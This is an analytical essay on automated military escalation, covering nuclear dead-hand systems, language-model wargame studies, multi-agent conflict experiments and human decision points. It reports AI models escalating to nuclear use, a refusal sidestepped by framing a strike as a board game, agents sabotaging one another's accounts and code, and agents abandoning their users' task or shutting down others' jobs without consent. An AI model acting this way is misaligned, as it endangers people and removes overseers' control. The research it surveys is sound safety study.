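The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the one Putin controlled, and the small difference in accident risk was not significant. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or that an unprecedented system would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

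Making an explicit nuclear threat produced a more consistent gain than automating the threat. Among the public, explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so the threatening state would face a better-armed opponent later. The participants also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was on. In a real crisis, a government would struggle to prove that it had not kept a hidden override, and without proof much of the advantage of automation could disappear.

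### The price of a false alarm

Whether such a system is worth having depends heavily on what it responds to. Suppose a state would count a neighbour's seizure of a border province as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000. Under human control, the chance of a seizure is 2% a year and the leaders would not respond with nuclear weapons, so the expected loss is 2 a year. An automated nuclear threat might halve the chance of a seizure to 1%, but the machine would carry out the threat, so the expected loss would rise to 1% × 10,000 = 100 a year, even without false alarms. The automated system would do better than human control only if the chance of a launch for any reason were below one in 5,000 a year.

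A system that responds only to a nuclear attack is easier to justify, because the state has already suffered the loss of 10,000 by the time the system responds. If automation reduces the chance of such an attack from 0.10% to 0.05% a year, it reduces the expected loss by 5 a year. Automation is then worth having if the chance of a false launch is below 0.05% a year, or one in 2,000 years.

Nobody could show from experience that a system was this reliable. Even if the true rate of false launches were 5.8% a year, more than a hundred times the limit, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 years. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, used sensors that detected explosions, which ruled out errors like the 1983 satellite warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. RAND still lists a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent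 nuclear war. The automated threat in the experiments depended on early-warning systems, so it lacked the protection of sensing explosions.

### Wars between lesser powers

For poorer or weaker states, a shortage of capable people may be a stronger reason to automate than speed or credibility. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether wars other than those between great powers, including civil and proxy wars, could lead to the use of poorly controlled AI. They call this the "most speculative" of their three hypotheses and do not estimate its probability.

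Kempkey and colleagues suggest that such wars could lead governments to deploy AI before making it safe, because delay puts them at a disadvantage. A long war also leaves a fragile state short of officials and officers, so its leaders might give AI systems access to intelligence, authority to issue commands and permission to act without approval. If something went wrong, outsiders might not see it or be able to reach the machines to shut them down. Kempkey and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that have their own aims, but overworked governments could give the same powers to software that only follows instructions.

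All of this requires that weaker states and armed groups obtain highly capable AI, and that making it safe reduces its speed or performance. Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that war could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems. Ukraine offers some support for that view, since it reportedly keeps its restrictions on AI attacks against people even though it is fighting a larger army and has strong reasons to hurry.

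### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, have fought in court over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused such terms on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

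The Pentagon argues that a supplier able to influence a model inside military systems is a security risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

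Pentagon policy still requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon plans to take people out of the loop. But if the ruling stands, suppliers will find it harder to insist on a stricter limit than the government's.

### Why armies may keep their people

The speed race assumes that software can do an officer's job well enough to be worth the risk. The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). He argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems and a stable legal order, whereas wars are rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to upset expectations. Automation therefore suits orderly tasks, and armies that want more of it will have to build more orderly procedures around it. That creates work for people, much as replacing horses with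 cars created a need for roads, garages and petrol stations.

Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write software for it that would work the first time. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and they could never test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually became reliable because people repaired it in the field, but a missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

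If Surikov and Danilevich are right, Perimeter supports Lindsay's view, because Soviet commanders had a design for full automation and rejected it. The drones in Ukraine mostly fit that view too, because recognising a vehicle from 500 metres away is a narrow task with plenty of examples to learn from, and people still make most of the decisions around it.

However, Lindsay's argument is more about whether automation will work than whether governments will try it. In the speed game, unreliable software increases the costs a and b, but a government that expects to lose without automation may underestimate or accept them. The missile defence programme continued for years after Parnas resigned in 1985.

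## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Researchers can estimate how strongly an AI model would respond to an opponent by watching it in a simulated crisis. Since 2024, they have done this with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask the models to lead or advise a state and record the models' choices.

In the first experiments, models tended to escalate. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of nations that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues put models and national security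 experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

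In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 rungs and numbered them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only a description of each rung. Every move at or above the first nuclear rung had a 5 to 15% chance of an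 accident that pushed it up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games reaching tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games reaching a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games reaching all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
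| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the rungs were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model ever chose one, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Threats seldom made opponents de-escalate. Opponents did so after 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves. After moves at or above the rung for tactical nuclear use, they did so 18% of the time according to the paper's main text and 14% according to its appendix. The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. In some of the other 73% of cases, opponents stayed at the same level rather than escalating.

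GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, to 900, which lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. Without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did, and the other models learned that they could safely escalate against it. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

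GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but two of its games ended that way after accidents escalated its moves. It had chosen a final warning in one game and, in the other, a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

At least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents when a move was unintended, but none ever did. They also interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. An accident could therefore have a lasting effect on the conflict even though one side could have identified it as a mistake from the start.

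Much of the news coverage featured the figure 95%. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling. The confusion starts in the paper, which gives 95% in its results as the share of games with nuclear signalling by both sides, and later as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both could be true, since 20 of 21 games is 95%. But the count of nuclear use includes every move at the rung for tactical use or above, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. Payne reports three cases in which a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The signalling figure is therefore safer to quote, and the percentages in the first row of the table may overstate how often the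 models used nuclear weapons.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested more models on shorter tasks. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which state the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure. Each of the eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

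The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

A model's five runs all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who asked only once could not know that the next answer might be quite different.

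Asking several times would expose this kind of disagreement, but consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Because it was so consistent, those recommendations probably came from a few particular scenarios. A government in one of those scenarios might get the same advice every time it asked.

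The answers also depended on which state the model was advising. The average share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that the difference may partly reflect how the two countries' real nuclear policies differ, so it is not necessarily bias. Still, a government that used such a model to predict North Korea's next move could overestimate the threat and act on that estimate.

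### How rules, prompts and roles change the result

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the rungs, and a large enough lead won the game. Both models therefore had a reason to try to stay ahead of each other, the same aim that makes one version of Richardson's arms race grow without limit. A threat to destroy cities scored its full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model had a reason to use one first. Nuclear exchanges reduced both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians.

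The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The leaders also had assigned personalities. The one with the larger army was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that called its own unpredictability a strategic tool may have been playing the part. The differences between models persisted when Payne had them play both leaders.

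These rules did not make a nuclear exchange inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made the incentive to launch even stronger. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game.

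GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs, even when its side was certain to win anyway. From that winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but never when it was in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the English prompt and the military situation the same, and told Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

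GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results show how much the design matters:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses for a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for up to 12–20 turns | 100% of games |
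| Touchent | Choose the last move when launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. But the results range from almost never to almost always, so no single number can describe how likely GPT-5.2 is to use them. A government would have to test the system with the instructions, goals and information it would have in a real crisis.

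### Comparisons with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. Without human players for comparison, it is hard to tell which results come from the models and which from the scenarios. People who wanted to win Payne's game might also have refused to make concessions, since they would have lost territory by conceding and nobody would really have died.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four exercises, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33% of second-round decisions.

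Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Claude and Gemini, smaller for the students, and smallest for ChatGPT. Escalation over time is therefore not unique to machines, and the scenarios probably caused part of it. The comparison used only 63 student decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and students may not decide as ministers or generals would.

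*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with historical records of what states did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This avoids relying on students, but the leaders in those disputes faced real consequences, and their crises differed from the simulated ones.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Models in crisis games are playing a part, but AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can also come into conflict over actual work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first.

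With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other with increasingly aggressive methods. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. This closely resembles Jervis's spiral, because each agent was only following its instructions but saw the others as hostile.

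Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or were still unsettled after four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Agents that made peace often worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

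This is encouraging, but peace was unusually easy to make because the agents were copies of one model, they could leave each other messages, and much of their hostility came from a misunderstanding. Governments at war may understand each other and still want incompatible things. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers abandoned the task their user had given them. If military drones abandoned their orders in this way, the fighting might end, but their governments would have lost control of them.

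Conflict between agents does not always escalate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 77 scenarios where several users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Giving each user a separate agent generally produced worse results for the group than using one agent for everyone. When they shared a computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent.

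Many of these agents did too little. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for one version of GPT-5.6. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, shutting down or shrinking each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a test that measured only the group's results could reward it.

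Paliskara and colleagues also found that an agent may act without seeing a message that was sent to it. In one set of tests, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had the request in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67%. The researchers then reran failed cases, with and without a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 46% without it. An automated force could likewise miss a ceasefire offer if it acts before processing the message.

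### What the experiments show about feedback

The tests by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues cannot show a feedback loop, because the opponent never gets to reply. Payne's games can, and some of them climbed quickly. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the outcome depended heavily on who was playing:

| Players | Highest rung reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850, a threat to destroy cities | 16 turns |
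| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575, a nuclear strike on a military base | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125, nuclear signalling | 40 turns |

The pattern fits the idea that both sides' gains together decide whether an exchange grows, though with so few games the difference could also be due to chance. GPT-5.2's restraint kept the second game lower on the escalation ladder than the first, but it also led to GPT-5.2's defeat.

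Payne's numbers do not measure response gain itself. They rank the rungs, but a move at 900 is not necessarily five times as harmful as one at 180. Both sides also move at once, so each model acts on a forecast of its opponent's move, which can be wrong. Gemini overestimated its opponents by 55 points on average, while GPT-5.2 underestimated them by 43. A model that expects too much aggression and tries to match it will escalate the conflict, as would software that overstates the size of each attack.

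Researchers could estimate the gain more directly by changing only the size of the opponent's attack. Suppose they tell a model about attacks that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and it recommends replies that would kill 8, 90 and 1,300. Its gain would rise from 0.8 to 1.3, so small clashes would tend to fade and large ones to grow. Repeating each question many times would also show how often the model recommends a reply far more violent than usual. In an automated exchange, one such reply might be enough to provoke the other side into escalating.

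Anthropic's experiment, in which agents fought over a shared program, is better evidence that conflict can feed itself than the nuclear games are, because the agents actually damaged each other's work and the sabotage got worse over time. However, the stakes were far lower than in a war, and older models failed to make peace most often. The nuclear games used GPT-5.2 and other models of its time, so they do not show whether the newest models would also be quicker to end a military crisis.

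### Whether AI could be a calming adviser

An AI model is more likely to advise a leader than to command nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but AI models already advise human strategists. Axios reports that the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid against Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover the assessments and options that leaders see before they decide.

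Payne's and Touchent's results are therefore not estimates of how often a government would launch. A leader can ignore a model's advice, and the effect of that advice depends partly on how readily people trust a machine. But a model that only advises can still influence a crisis, for instance by describing an accident as an attack or leaving a possible concession off its list of options.

Models can also play the enemy in training exercises. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates a NATO crisis wargame that uses them this way. If such a model never makes concessions, officers might learn to expect the same from real opponents and give up on negotiation too early.

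AI could also make crises safer. A model does not get tired, want revenge or worry about the next election. When a leader has only minutes to decide, it could search for innocent explanations of a warning in seconds. It could also explain how a defensive measure might look to the other side, which could help stop escalation caused by misreading an opponent.

Some of the experiments support this case. In one game, Payne prompted Claude with intelligence that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack. Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. A few turns later, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios. The explanations Solopova and colleagues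 collected also stressed stability, cooperation and lower risk.

But recognising a spiral did not reliably lead to restraint. In another of Payne's games, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would invite further pressure. The models in Solopova and colleagues' study also chose more severe actions in the second round while explaining their choices in cooperative language. So a calm explanation is weak evidence that a model's recommendation is cautious.

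The accidents in Payne's tournament are a more serious problem for the idea of AI as a calm adviser. Calm advice would be most valuable when a frightening event is really a mistake, yet the models treated such events as intentional. They did so even though accidents were a known possibility and had happened to many of the models themselves.

Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools partly because they lack this fear. If so, an AI adviser that makes a leader less afraid could remove a reason to hold back. But if the leader is about to attack out of panic, reducing that fear could prevent the attack.

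The models in these studies had to win a contest or choose a response, and none was specifically assigned to prevent a war. A system designed to look for false alarms and suggest ways to back down might give much better advice. Researchers could test this by giving such a system to some teams of experienced officials but not to others, then comparing the teams' decisions in the same simulated crisis. Some of the warnings would have to be of real attacks within the simulation, because a system that always recommends waiting would score very well if every warning were false.

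## Human decision points: where they sit and when they work

A human decision point is a step that an automated process cannot pass until an authorised person decides. It is meant to let someone notice a mistake, such as an AI adviser describing an accident as an attack, and stop what follows before it does much harm. An army can put decision points at several places in the same operation, and where it puts them affects both the workload and the kinds of mistake a person can prevent.

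### Following one decision through an automated force

Suppose an automated force guards a disputed border. A sensor picks up a vehicle, software labels it a missile launcher, and a drone attacks it. The other side's machines shoot back, and the software proposes a larger strike. Existing systems already connect many of these steps. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

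If the force recommends 600 targets and fires 1,800 shots in an eight-hour shift, one person at each possible decision point would have this workload:

| Decision | How often | Time for each | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission | Once | Hours or days | A badly chosen area, kind of target or end date | Anything that changes after launch |
| Approving targets | 600 a shift | 48 seconds | An attack on a wrongly labelled target | A rise in attacks on both sides |
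| Approving each shot | 1,800 a shift | 16 seconds | An attack on a scene that has just changed | A rise in attacks on both sides |
| Approving a move up the ladder | A few times | Minutes to hours | Heavier weapons or new kinds of target | More and more attacks on the same rung |
| Restarting after a pause | Once per pause | As long as the pause lasts | Fighting that resumes by default | Damage before the pause |

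More staff would solve much of the problem with approving targets. Spending ten minutes on each of 600 targets would take 100 hours, which 13 officers working in parallel could finish in an eight-hour shift. An army could probably spare them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. But approving each target would still take ten minutes, and a mobile launcher might be gone by then.

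Extra staff would help less with approving shots, because the time available depends on the weapon, not the length of the queue. A former operator of the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells, said that pressing the button to authorise firing was already close to the limit of how fast people can react (quoted by DiNapoli, 2026, in *The End of the Loop*). Fighter pilots who supervise armed drones may have the same difficulty. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing from a rapidly presented list of targets might not notice that the software had wrongly marked a civilian aircraft as a threat.

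Requiring a person to approve each new step in escalation takes far less work and deals with escalation directly. A person might have to approve the first strike across the border, the first attack on an airbase, or the first use of a heavier weapon. But an exchange can grow a great deal without any single reply looking like a new step, if each is only slightly larger than the last and uses the same drones against the same kind of target.

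### What a working decision point needs

The person at a decision point needs enough time, information that does not come only from the machine, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. The system also needs a safe default if no answer comes. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* similarly divides the requirements into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. It notes that opaque software reduces understanding, a high volume of targets reduces time, and irreversible actions remove the chance to intervene. Fixing only one of these problems therefore doesn't restore control.

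Independent information can help a reviewer more than extra time. Suppose 60 of the 600 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer with a separate source, such as a recent photograph from another sensor, might miss one error in ten and let 6 wrong attacks through. A reviewer who sees only the machine's picture and its label might miss six in ten and let 36 through. Another minute looking at the same picture would help little.

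Refusing must also be a normal part of the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says overseers should know they may override the system, should be trained on cases where it is wrong, and should not have their careers hurt by overriding it. When superiors track an officer's approvals per hour, every refusal counts against the officer, even if no rule forbids refusing.

The safe default when nobody answers a request depends on the action. The system should hold fire if the request is to attack a vehicle, but if a rocket is falling on a barracks, it should probably shoot the rocket down, because interception harms few people and waiting could kill many. Holding fire by default lets an enemy disable the force by jamming its communications, but attacking by default is worse, because jamming alone could trigger an attack.

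### Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* notes that the computer rated the data as highly reliable. But Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

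His reasoning shows that a person can add background knowledge about how likely an attack is. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Only about 1% of alarms are then real, whatever confidence level the computer reports. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, about 91% of alarms are real. Background knowledge therefore helps people recognise false alarms in calm periods, but it does little to help in a crisis, when they need a second sensor.

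The Lieber Institute article says Petrov's decision averted nuclear war. It may have, but he could only report the warning. The Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch and might have doubted the warning too.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew believed a fighter was attacking. They sent radio warnings, but the airliner did not answer.

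During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in automatic aircraft tracking and in the system for telling friend from enemy. They also blame an established practice of leaving decisions to the automated settings.

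| Condition | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes, enough to think | Minutes, during a gun battle | Very little |
| Independent information | Radar, and knowledge of how an attack should look | Correct data available, but the crew rejected it | Little beyond the system's own label |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |
| No penalty for refusing | Uncertain | Holding fire seemed to risk the ship | Holding fire seemed to risk the unit |
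| Safe default | Yes, no launch without orders from above | No, the crew took silence as a sign of hostility | No, practice favoured the machine's choice |

Petrov was right to distrust his machine, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust theirs, so a general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would have made one of these cases worse. Holding fire would have been right in all three cases, but it is not always right. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's crew. Commanders in the Gulf the following year knew that holding fire could get their own crews killed.

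### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people accept a machine's mistakes, which three famous cases cannot show. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, after they answered, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst made a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

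People who knew a little about AI followed it most. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence. But changing an answer was often right, and participants averaged only 53% correct in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help from a well-tested system.

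Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

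This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered in return for a small course credit, they took the test three years after the public did, and no lives were at stake.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the analysis seems to include many rounds where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

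People deferred to the advice far more often when they could not check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants identified it from memory as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

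| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. They were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the prospect of killing civilians still deterred some of them. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures might help, but participants in these experiments had already committed to their own answer and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

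The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements and tested members of the public and students. But the difference fits the idea that independent information matters, since the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory.

Replacing the machine with a human adviser may not help much. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed did so again. No group answered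 three times without advice, so some of these changes may have come from being asked repeatedly. Still, the results suggest that a reviewer should see the arguments for and against an attack together.

Tiredness adds to the difficulty. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues to possible targets did not improve alert operators' detection, but performance with the cues did not decline with fatigue.

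Each of these experiments involved a single target or moral choice. No participants were asked to approve a larger response in an escalating exchange, where following the advice might lead to war even if it was accurate about every target.

### How long people take in real wars

An Israeli intelligence source told the Guardian that he spent 20 seconds reviewing each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, and that he had "zero added-value as a human" (quoted in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*). *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that officers used the time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person.

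The same source said he handled dozens of targets a day. Even 90 targets at 20 seconds each would take only half an hour, so the number of targets does not by itself explain the haste. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, say that early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required. Both accounts could be partly true. An officer may be free to take longer but spend only 20 seconds because the rules require no more. Stricter rules might solve that problem, but more staff would not.

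Public sources on the Iran campaign give the number of targets but not how long people spent reviewing each one. After three weeks, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). At that rate, one officer reviewing every target around the clock would have had about three to five minutes for each. American policy requires people to select all targets, but Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the process move faster than people can check it.

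An American missile hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played any part. If the mistake came from an outdated record, a reviewer who consulted the same record would have approved the strike no matter how long they took.

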